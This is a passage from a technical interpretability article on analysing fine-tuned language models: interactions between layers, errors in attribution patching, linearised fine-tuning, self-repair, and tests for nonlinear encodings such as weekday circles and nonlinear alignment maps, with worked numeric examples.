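| Early layers | Late layers | Halves that need each other | Halves that duplicate each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −2 | −2 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −1 | 1.5 |
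| Base | Fine-tuned | −1 | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | | +2 | −3 |

In the third column, each half adds 1 alone and the two together add 4, so the interaction accounts for half of the change. In the last column, each half adds 3.5 alone, but the two together add only 4. The scores should be in log odds because a probability scale can produce an interaction by itself.

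An investigator who has patched every position of one layer in both directions already has all four scores. Copying fine-tuned states into the base model gives $B_{10}$, and copying base states into the fine-tuned model gives $B_{01}$. It follows that

$$R'-R=\frac{I}{B_{11}-B_{00}}.$$

With the shares of 60% and 25% from the section on measurement and a full difference of 4, the interaction is −1.4, so the two halves of the change partly duplicate each other.

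Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, applied this design to seven models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, with the boundary at layer 19 of 32. The score was the log odds between the tokens that the base and fine-tuned models preferred at the first point where their answers diverged. For OpenMath2, a model trained on mathematics, the late layers raised the score on mathematical prompts by 3.43 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed its own, so the interaction was close to zero. A large change in the late layers can therefore have almost the same effect whether the early layers come from the base model or the fine-tuned one.

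In instruction-tuned models, by contrast, the effect of the late layers depended on the early layers. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from different families, the late layers added 0.76 on average after base early layers and 2.44 after fine-tuned ones. The difference between these effects, 1.68, is the interaction, and it is more than two thirds of the 2.44. The interaction was positive in all five families at every boundary tried between early and late layers. It fell from 1.80 with the boundary at half depth to 0.34 when only the last layer counted as late. These figures are for the first token on which the two models in a pair disagree. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large.

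To find out what makes the halves depend on each other, Zhou trained pairs of LoRA fine-tunes to give identical answers as plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One fine-tune in each pair received the format as an ordinary instruction and the other as a made-up code. The code raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The increase was positive for all three training seeds in both models, but ranged from 3.1 to 9.5 across the Qwen seeds. This may be because the base model's early layers can already interpret "answer in JSON", while only the fine-tuned early layers can interpret the code. In Llama, the interaction was between −3.8 and −6.2 with ordinary instructions and remained negative with the code in two of three runs.

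A hybrid network can also score outside the range between the two models it combines. *Represented but misread* measures how well a model's answers separate human from AI-written texts, using the discriminability index $d'$. The base version of the Apertus model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Fine-tuned early layers with base late layers scored −0.50, and the opposite combination scored 0.59. The interaction is 0.30, but each hybrid's score is uncertain by 0.2 or more, so the interaction may not differ from zero. On a second task, which fine-tuning had changed little, the hybrids scored close to the original two models. This suggests that joining layers from two models doesn't disturb every judgement, although the second task was much easier, and scores near chance are easier to disturb.

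*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) builds both hybrids at every layer boundary of three speech models, using checkpoints from different points in fine-tuning. Doing the same with text models could show when in training an interaction appears.

### The second-order form

Curvature in the network's output determines the interaction between two small changes. Let $F(h)$ be the score for a state $h$, $g$ its gradient and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. For a small shift $d$,

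$$F(h+d)\approx F(h)+g^\top d+\tfrac12 d^\top Hd.$$

Substituting $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_1+d_2$ into the formula for $I$ cancels $F(h)$, the gradient terms and the terms that contain only one of the shifts. What remains is

$$I\approx\tfrac12\left(d_1^\top Hd_2+d_2^\top Hd_1\right)=d_1^\top Hd_2.$$

The same formula holds for changes in weights if $H$ contains the second derivatives with respect to the weights. In the opening section's example, the two weights each rise by 0.5 and their mixed second derivative is 1, so the formula gives the exact interaction, $0.5\times1\times0.5=0.25$.

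As that example shows, an interaction between early and late weights is not evidence of a nonlinear function. Two shifts in the state of a network with fixed weights are a stricter test, since they can interact only if something later in the network is nonlinear. In a transformer there are three main sources:

- **Attention.** The network multiplies attention weights by values. Suppose a later token gives an earlier one 10% of its attention and the earlier token's value is 1, for a contribution of 0.1. Raising the attention to 50% gives 0.5, and raising the value to 3 gives 0.3, but doing both gives 1.5. The interaction is 0.8. The attention weights themselves come from products of queries and keys, followed by a nonlinear function (softmax) that makes them sum to one.
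- **MLP activation functions.** One shift can bring a neuron close to the point where it becomes active, and a second can push it over. Many current models also use gated MLPs, which multiply two readings of the state.
- **Normalisation.** Each layer rescales the state before reading it. A shift that doubles the size of the state halves the effect that any other shift has on the layer's input.

The second-order formula can miss thresholds. It predicts no interaction for the ReLU neuron in the opening section, because the neuron's second derivative is zero at the starting point. Second derivatives are useful for choosing which pairs to test, but the four runs are still needed to measure the interaction.

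### Scaling a shift and freezing attention

An investigator can find a threshold by multiplying a shift by a range of factors and plotting the score. Suppose the log odds rise by 0 at a quarter of the shift's natural size, 0.1 at half, 1.7 at three quarters and 2.0 at full size. The threshold lies between half and three quarters, and the effect then begins to level off. A patch with the right direction but half the right size would recover only 5% of the effect. The interaction between the two halves of the shift is $2.0-0.1-0.1=1.8$.

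*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) shows the opposite pattern for one connection in a network. As the patch approached full size, the effect grew more and more slowly, so the initial slope overestimated the final effect. The connection was an outlier chosen for closer study, so it illustrates the pattern but is not typical.

Freezing attention can show where an interaction comes from. The investigator saves the later layers' attention weights from the unpatched run and reuses them in all four runs. If the interaction disappears, it depended on changes in what later tokens attend to. If it remains, the investigator can also fix the normalisation factors, which leaves the MLPs as the main remaining source. Tanyel and Ayvaz's whole-state patches kept most of their effect when attention was frozen, but an interaction between two shifts could depend more on attention.

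### Comparing gradient estimates with real patches

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect as $g^\top d$, the dot product of the score's gradient $g$ and the shift $d$ in the component's output. One backward pass gives the estimate for every component. The estimate would be exact if the score were linear in the component's output, so its error measures the departure from linearity. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) writes this error as $\tfrac12d^\top Hd$ plus a remainder, where $H$ is the Hessian of the score.

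The error in a gradient estimate comes from curvature along a single shift, while an interaction comes from curvature between two shifts. To separate them, an investigator can first compare each gradient estimate with the measured effect of patching that component, then measure interactions by comparing the sum of these measured effects with the effect of patching the components together.

Zhang and Wang measured the errors by patching between two inputs to one model. The figures below are the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task about John and Mary from earlier sections, with the names swapped. In "facts", a random token replaces one token in a factual prompt.

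| Model and task | Gradient estimate | With second-order correction | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction adds $\tfrac12d^\top Hd$ and takes roughly three times as much compute as a backward pass. In Pythia, the shift was too large for a second-order formula, and the correction made the estimate worse. Splitting the shift into five steps and correcting each one solved this, but hardly helped with facts. This is puzzling because the estimate should converge on the true effect as the steps along a smooth path get smaller. Either the score changes abruptly between steps or something other than curvature contributes to the error.

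The curvature mostly arises after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the second derivative through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. An investigator therefore can't predict the error by checking whether a neuron is near the bend in its own activation function.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reports a weak relationship between estimated and real effects, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 and a best-fit slope of 0.53. The estimates were noisy, but the slope isn't evidence that they were systematically too large. The paper takes the slope to mean that they were about twice too large, but a weak correlation flattens the best-fit line even when two sets of scores have the same spread. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, almost the same as the slope,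 so the estimates and real effects had nearly equal spread.

Real patches of a few components can improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. The other components' errors on a prompt tended to have the same sign. They patched a small sample of components, took the median error and added it to the estimates for the components they hadn't patched. For MLP neurons in models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 11% to 26% compared with spending the same time on real patches of the components with the largest estimates. The remaining error was about 1% of the total effect, far below the errors in the table. This is probably partly because a single neuron makes a small shift, and second-order errors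 shrink with the square of the shift's size.

Errors also recur across prompts, but less dependably. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on a factual task, but raised it by 52% on the names task in one model. All these corrections apply to components patched one at a time. As Zhang and colleagues point out, accurate estimates of single effects don't guarantee that a set of components will work as expected when patched together.

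### Fine-tuning as a first-order change in the weights

The same comparison works for the whole fine-tune. If $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the base and fine-tuned weights, the first-order expansion of the model's output is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

In this linearised model, the effects of separate weight changes add up exactly, so every interaction is zero. Its recovered share measures how much of the behaviour the weight changes would produce if each affected the output linearly and independently of the others. In the two-weight example, the true output rises from 1 to 2.25 and the expansion predicts a rise to 2, so the recovered share is 80%.

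*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. If the expansion holds and the gradients stay nearly constant during training, fine-tuning is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training examples. Here, the similarity between two inputs is the dot product of their gradients.

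Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met both conditions. But the threshold for linearity was generous, because a task passed if the linearised model recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The result also depended on phrasing the task as a natural fill-in-the-blank question. On tasks where the kernel was 3 points behind fine-tuning with such a prompt, it was up to 16 points behind without one.

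Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, made the expansion more accurate by penalising the weights' distance from their original values during training. They fine-tuned the same model with LoRA. On SST-2, where the task is to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, the strongest penalty reduced the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart from 0.54 to 0.32, but also lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.3%. A weak penalty slightly increased the divergence.

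These divergences are large for a choice between two answers. A model that is 95% sure of one answer has a divergence of about 0.5 from a model that gives each answer 50%. On a grammar task, the divergences were lower, at 0.21 without the penalty and 0.11 with the strongest penalty, which also cut accuracy by five points. The results support the claim that a penalty can bring fine-tuning closer to its linear approximation, but they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning is nearly linear.

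For larger models, *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports first-order errors of 0.018 on SST-2 and 0.0075 on a coin-flip task for Llama-3.1-8B, and calls errors of this size negligible. Whether they are negligible depends on how much fine-tuning changed the output, since an error of 0.018 is small compared with a change of 1 but nearly as large as a change of 0.02.

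Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, extend the claim to reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. They report that the expansion often approximates the trained models well and that the models' internal features barely drift. They use these results to explain why such training mostly improves performance on problems the base model can already solve, and they suggest that long training on hard problems eventually takes a model out of the linear regime. They too measure the match by KL divergence, which needs to be converted into a recovered share because the base model would also have a low average divergence from the trained one if training changed the predictions at only a few tokens.

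The interaction of 1.68 in log odds that Zhou found is impossible in a linearised model, so the expansion must fail for those instruction-tuned models, at least at the tokens where they disagree with their base models. OpenMath2's near-zero interaction is compatible with the expansion but doesn't show that it holds, because each half's effect could still be nonlinear.

### Self-repair

As the section on measurement mentioned, a model can compensate for a disrupted component, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer changed its output and made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so could train a model to compensate.

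Self-repair is measured as the difference between a head's direct effect and the total effect of removing it. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct token, with everything later held fixed. The total effect also includes the response of later components. In the work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, self-repair came to about 70% of the direct effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applies this measurement to individual heads in several models, including Pythia-1B over a million tokens. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was only partial.

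Some of this compensation occurs because heads that normally suppress the right answer suppress it less. On the names task in GPT-2 Small, three heads copy the right name to the output, and two later heads suppress names that earlier layers already favour. When the three copying heads are disabled, the right name is less favoured by the time it reaches the two later heads, so they suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to those two heads.

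In the two-by-two design, self-repair appears as a negative interaction. Suppose the log odds are 2 with both heads A and B, 1.7 without A, 1.8 without B and −1 without either. Removing only A lowers the log odds by 0.3 and removing only B by 0.2, but removing both lowers them by 3. An investigator who restored one head at a time to its base-model state would conclude that neither contributes much to the fine-tuned behaviour.

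The bias also affects patches into the base model. If fine-tuning strengthened a copying head, moving its new output into the base model could make the opposing heads respond more strongly, which would hide part of its contribution. Holding later components at their saved outputs gives the head's direct effect and shows how much of the contribution they offset. The total effect is still needed, because a head may affect the output mostly by passing information to later components.

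### Too many pairs to test

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs, and 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs. Testing every pair with real patches is infeasible for neurons and takes a lot of compute even for heads. Some interactions may also involve three or more parts.

Grouping makes the search manageable. Dividing 32 layers into eight groups of four leaves 28 pairs of groups, which require 28 joint patches, eight single patches and one unpatched run. If two groups interact strongly, the investigator can then test the 16 pairs made up of one layer from each group. The four groups of MLP neurons in the DPO toxicity study would need only six joint patches, which could show whether the later groups added so much to the recovered share because they depended on the earlier ones.

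To second order, the interaction between two groups of components is the sum of the interactions between members of one group and members of the other. Positive and negative interactions can cancel, so members may still interact when the test gives zero. The test is therefore worth repeating with the components divided differently.

Second derivatives offer a faster way to choose candidates. If $H$ covers all the components' activations together, measuring all pairs among $n$ components needs only $n$ products of $H$ with a vector, rather than the order of $n^2$ that Zhang and Wang estimate. The dot product of $Hd_1$ with any other component's shift gives that component's interaction with component 1.

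Zhang and colleagues use an even cheaper probe for another purpose. They give every component's shift a random sign, $z_i=\pm1$, and compute a single product for the whole combination. With $G_{ij}=d_i^\top Hd_j$, the result for component $i$ is

$$G_{ii}+\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}z_iz_j.$$

Averaging over many sets of signs leaves $G_{ii}$, the component's own curvature, which they use to correct attribution patching. The variance across sets of signs is $\sum_{j\neq i}G_{ij}^2$, the component's total squared interaction with all the others, though they treat it as noise. Around fifty probes should estimate this variance to within roughly 20%, and the components with the highest values are the ones to test with real patches. This method can miss thresholds, as can every method based on second derivatives.

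Testing pairs of parts only by adding them to the base model can also miss interactions among three parts. If a behaviour needs A, B and C together, adding any one or two of them has no effect, so every pairwise interaction measured this way is zero. Removing parts from the fine-tuned model reveals the dependence, because removing any one of the three removes the behaviour, and removing a second makes no further difference.

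### Interactions and nonlinear encodings

Two parts of a change can interact even when each is encoded linearly. Suppose fine-tuning raises $s_1$ and $s_2$, the state's components along two directions, from 0 to 1 each, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1+s_2-1.5)$. Patching either direction alone leaves the neuron's output at 0, while patching both raises it to 0.5. The whole effect is an interaction, yet a two-direction patch recovers all of it. In a rank sweep, the recovered share would jump from 0% to 100% when the second direction is added.

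A joint patch along the chosen directions includes every interaction among them, so the deciding test is still to compare it with a whole-state patch at the same site. If the two patches have the same effect, a linear description of that site is enough for this behaviour, however strongly the directions interact. If the joint patch has a smaller effect, the part of the state it leaves out matters, either alone or in combination with those directions.

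## Testing for nonlinear encodings

Take a state with two coordinates, each always 1 or −1, and a model that shows a behaviour only when their product is 1. The states with the behaviour are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the states without it are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so the difference between the class averages is zero and gives no steering vector. No single direction separates the two classes either, and a linear probe can get at most three of the four states right. Later layers could still use the product easily. For these states

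$$ab=\tfrac12\big(|a+b|-|a-b|\big),$$

and an MLP can build each absolute value from two ReLU neurons.

Suppose the base model never shows the behaviour, and fine-tuning changes one coordinate on each prompt so that the product becomes 1. The log odds are twice the product.

| Base state | Fine-tuned state | Base log odds | First coordinate copied | Second coordinate copied | Both copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
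| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Recovered share** | | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The shifts average to zero, so the constant vector has no effect. Copying either coordinate, or patching along any other single direction, recovers half of the behaviour, while copying the plane recovers all of it. Successful subspace patching therefore shows only that the plane contains the information, not that the network encodes the behaviour linearly. When a steering vector fails, the information may still lie in a small subspace.

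A trained vector can succeed here for the wrong reason, by creating states that neither model ever produces on its own. Adding (2, 2) moves the two base states to (3, 1) and (1, 3). The product is 3 in both, so the behaviour appears on every prompt.

Whether this example counts as nonlinear depends on the variable. The state encodes each coordinate linearly, and only their product is nonlinear. In the previous section's terms, the same network has two linear variables that interact. As with the Othello probes in the opening section, a claim of nonlinear encoding means little unless it specifies the variable.

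Subspace patching can copy nonlinearly encoded information if it covers enough directions, because patching every direction copies the whole state. But a nonlinear encoding can raise the number of directions needed. Suppose a variable has seven possible values, and the network gives each value its own direction at right angles to the others. One number can describe the variable, but a patch needs six directions to copy every possible change in it. Patching only two would fail to reproduce part of the behaviour.

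### Circles for days and months

The best-known multidimensional features in language models are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for multidimensional features with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that point in similar ways, and in some groups the days of the week or the months were arranged in a circle. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together.

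As they acknowledge, that definition concerns the distribution of the states, not their effects. If the four states in the product example are equally common, the two coordinates are independent and the plane counts as reducible, even though the behaviour depends on both coordinates jointly.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the state to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole state from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than copying the top five principal components, but that comparison favours the circle, because the principal-component patch left the rest of the state unchanged, and that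 part could still encode the original day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so finding circles in a model does not show that it can compute with them.

A patch with two directions can copy a whole circle, and Engels and colleagues agree that the circles are linear in that sense. Circles are therefore a good explanation when a constant vector or a one-direction patch fails, but a poor one for behaviour that is still missing after a rank sweep.

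The meaning of the points between the days is less clear. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small, at most 6.3° for clock times, whereas neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

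Gupta and colleagues then intervened on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state up to halfway along the circle towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model does encode the time of day in a way that affects its answers, but along a different, fairly ordinary direction.

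Steering around the circle at layer 2 changed the output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the same steering changed the output more smoothly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better described as seven separate states than as a continuous ring. The logits for weekday names produce much, but not all, of the stepped pattern. A concept with seven values may also be unusually likely to behave this way.

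If fine-tuned behaviours have similar steps, a patch that moves the state a third of the way towards its fine-tuned position may have no effect. Scaling the shift, as described in the section on interactions, would reveal this. A smooth curve fitted through the fine-tuned states may also pass through regions that the network never uses.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

A stronger departure from linearity comes from much smaller networks. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained gated recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. Such a network reads one symbol at a time and has to hold the whole sequence in a single state. The smallest networks appeared to use the same directions for every position and to distinguish the positions by scale:

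$$h\approx\sum_j\gamma_j\,e(x_j),$$

where $e(x_j)$ is a vector for the symbol at position $j$ and $\gamma_j$ shrinks as the sequence goes on.

Decimal numbers work in the same way. The number 37 has a 3 at scale 10 and a 7 at scale 1. Copying the number copies both digits, and reading the 7 requires working out the 3 first and subtracting 30. But once the first digit is known to be 3, adding 20 changes it to 5. Csordás and colleagues edited the networks similarly. To replace symbol A with symbol B at position $j$, they added a vector for B minus a vector for A, scaled for that position. They compared this with versions of DAS that searched for a separate linear subspace for each symbol or for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The figures are the accuracy of the network's output after each kind of edit.

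| Size of state | Subspace per symbol | Subspace per pair | Edit by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The tests in the first two columns aren't equally demanding, because the symbol test replaced about half the positions at once and the pair test replaced one symbol at a time. Still, both linear methods fail completely on the smallest networks. DAS can work at this size, since it found linear subspaces in equally small networks that wrote out the sequence without reading their own previous outputs.

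The largest networks, in the bottom row, have a separate linear subspace for each position, yet the edit by magnitude works on them 94% of the time. The success of an intervention based on a nonlinear hypothesis therefore does not rule out a linear encoding.

Even the magnitude code is a sum of vectors. If fine-tuning always changed the second stored symbol from A to B, the state would shift by the same vector on every input, and adding that vector would reproduce the change. Attempts to isolate one position in a subspace fail under this code, but a patch that copies the measured shift from one model to the other may still work.

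A transformer also has less need for this kind of encoding, because it keeps a separate state for every token and can attend to earlier ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) states that nobody has yet found a nonlinear encoding of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. The version containing this statement already cites 2026 work on curved representations. The weekday results are not a counterexample, because the days lie in a plane and the time of day has its own direction. But the lack of examples is only moderate evidence against nonlinear encodings, since almost every method researchers use to look for causal variables can find only linearly encoded ones.

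### Splitting sparse-autoencoder error

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more direct measure of nonlinearity. The state $\hat h$ that they rebuild never quite matches the original. It is tempting to treat the error $e(h)=h-\hat h$ as the part of the state that linear features can't describe. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests this idea by dividing the error in two. A linear map, fitted to predict the error from the state, gives

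$$e(h)=Bh+c+n(h),$$

where $Bh+c$ is the linearly predictable part and $n(h)$ is the rest.

In an experiment on layer 20 of a Gemma model, with a dictionary of about 16,000 features, new autoencoders were trained separately on the linear and nonlinear parts. Those trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed their target less accurately, and their features were harder to interpret. The length of the nonlinear part was also harder to predict from the state. The paper suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that the original autoencoder has not yet learned. The linear part may shrink as autoencoders improve.

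But "nonlinear" here describes how the autoencoder's error depends on the state, and the autoencoder is itself a nonlinear function. Suppose the state holds a single feature of strength $s$, and the autoencoder outputs $s$ when it is at least 0.5 and zero otherwise. For strengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0. The best linear fit explains 45% of the variance in these errors and leaves 55% as nonlinear, although the state encodes the feature linearly. A large nonlinear part may therefore reflect the autoencoder's threshold more than the network.

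An investigator can apply the same split to a fine-tune by using one autoencoder and one fitted map $B$ for both models. The difference $d=h_{\text{ft}}-h_{\text{base}}$ then breaks exactly into three pieces:

$$d=(\hat h_{\text{ft}}-\hat h_{\text{base}})+Bd+\big(n(h_{\text{ft}})-n(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

Adding each piece to the base state, alone and in combination, shows which pieces produce the behaviour. If the third piece matters, the next step is to compute an SVD of it across prompts. If a few directions account for its effect, an ordinary subspace patch could have copied it, and the autoencoder had simply failed to represent it.

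### Similar states with different sparse features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did use sparse autoencoders to study fine-tuning, though by comparing features instead of splitting the error. The study fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed the states before and after training through an autoencoder trained on the original model. These are the average cosine similarities at layer 22, the deepest of the three layers measured, at the end of training:

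| Task | Raw states | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The paper's introduction gives an even lower figure, 0.509, for logical inference at the same layer. Chopra takes the contrast to mean that fine-tuning rewrites particular features while apparently leaving the overall geometry undisturbed. The change barely shows in the raw states. It may be nonlinear, but there are several simpler explanations.

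Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by 28% of their length, which could easily be enough to change behaviour.

A second possible explanation is that the raw states share a large component which the autoencoder removes. Suppose the base state is (10, 1, 0) and the fine-tuned state is (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99. The autoencoders in this study subtract a fixed vector before they compute the features. If that vector is (10, 0, 0) and the features are the other two coordinates, the feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is zero even though every step is linear. Subtracting the average base state from both sets of raw states before comparing them would show how much of the contrast comes from the shared component.

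Thresholds can add to the effect. If a feature's threshold is 1, it disappears when its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95. A large dictionary may also contain near-duplicate features, so that a slight shift replaces one with another. The feature vectors then look very different, although the rebuilt states hardly change. Chopra saw the same pattern with dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 features. This is evidence against an explanation that applies only to the largest dictionary, but thresholds could still contribute, since the smaller dictionaries have them too.

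The autoencoder also never saw fine-tuned states during its training. Chopra argues correctly that, because its weights stay frozen, any change in the features reflects a real shift in the model's states. But the size of that change also depends on how the autoencoder responds to unfamiliar input. Random shifts of the same length as the fine-tuning shift would be a useful baseline. If they also reduced the similarity to about 0.6, we could infer little from the low figure about what fine-tuning did.

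Chopra's SVD fits a linear account reasonably well. At layer 7, one direction explained 68% to 89% of the variance in the differences between the two sets of states, depending on the task. At layer 22, the largest of the directions that changed an unusual number of features explained 17% to 33%. This looks like a concentrated shift that spreads out in later layers, as happened with the rank-one updates in the months task. None of these similarities measures behaviour, so choosing between the readings would require running a rank sweep on the raw differences and scoring the output.

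### Any algorithm in any network

When linear patches leave something unexplained, an obvious response is to look for the information with a more flexible method. Subspace patching rotates the state, replaces some coordinates and rotates back. The nonlinear version replaces the rotation with any reversible function $\varphi$, known as an alignment map:

$$h_{\text{patched}}=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{base}})\text{ with chosen coordinates taken from }\varphi(h_{\text{ft}})\big).$$

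In the product example, $\varphi(a,b)=(ab,\,b)$ works for all four states, which no single direction in the original state can do. It maps the base state (1, −1) to (−1, −1). Copying 1 into the first coordinate gives (1, −1), and reversing the map gives the state (−1, −1), where the product is now 1 and $b$ is unchanged.

The trouble is that a sufficiently flexible map can do this for variables the network doesn't use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, if nothing restricts the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that performs the task. Every intervention on the algorithm's variables then has a matching intervention on the network with the same result. The theorem requires five conditions:

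1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild for language models. In the proof, every input leaves a unique state, so the map can recover the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variables and give each one its own coordinate. After a patch, the map computes the algorithm's new output and selects a state that makes the network produce it. Because the map computes the algorithm, the network only has to preserve the input and respond to the state it receives.

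The theorem doesn't promise that training will find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to look for one. The task was indirect object identification (working out who gave something to whom), and the algorithm's variable was the order of the names. They scored each map by how often the patched model gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. In Pythia models with random weights, the score was 100% at every size. These models can't do the task, so they fail the theorem's last condition, and the theorem doesn't cover this result. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of objects, the maps scored over 80% in a small network with random weights.

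Scores depended heavily on the complexity of the map. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which starts to learn the names task at around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before any training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training advanced. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. On the comparison task, linear maps found the variables in early layers but no longer in the third, while nonlinear maps found them in every layer.

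However, no map reliably aligned the comparison network with an algorithm that first copies one of its inputs, apparently because the maps were too small. Geiger and colleagues cite this kind of difficulty as a sign that the required maps are contrived. Their point is fair for this algorithm, but the perfect scores on random language models came from maps of modest size.

Suppose 16 directions recover 60% of a behaviour and a nonlinear map recovers the rest. The map may be using information that the directions do not capture, or it may be detecting which model or prompt a state came from and then outputting a base-model state that produces the desired answer. The parasite features described earlier show that even nearly linear maps can make false connections, and a nonlinear map has far more ways to do so.

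### Controls for a nonlinear claim

As with DAS, the whole-state patch gives an upper limit on what an encoding at that site can explain. If it recovers 70% where the 16 directions recovered 60%, a nonlinear encoding there can explain at most ten more percentage points. The investigator should also extend the linear rank sweep before testing a nonlinear map. If, in another experiment, four nonlinear coordinates and twelve linear directions both recover 70%, the nonlinear map may describe the same information more compactly, but it recovers nothing that linear patching missed.

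The map should be as simple as the hypothesis allows. The product hypothesis needs only pairwise products, and 16 coordinates have 136 of them, counting squares. For the magnitude code, Csordás and colleagues similarly used a formula for how the scale changes with position instead of a general-purpose network. Starting with linear maps and adding complexity in stages shows where the score improves. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, but random networks give a practical limit. A map that succeeds on an untrained, random network is too flexible to provide evidence about a trained one.

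A random network is only a minimum baseline for a fine-tuned model, because the base model already has a lot of structure that a map can exploit. A stricter baseline is to train the same kind of map on the states of the harmless fine-tune suggested for DAS.

Held-out inputs need to differ from the training inputs in content, not only in wording. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new examples that used the same set of names, but failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A random split of the prompts would have hidden this failure. For a fine-tune that gives bad medical advice, one could train the map on questions about heart disease and test it on questions about skin conditions.

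These example results are invented and assume that the whole-state patch recovers 70%. The harmless column gives the apparent recovery with a map trained on the harmless fine-tune.

| Map, copying four coordinates | Same topics | New topics | Harmless fine-tune |
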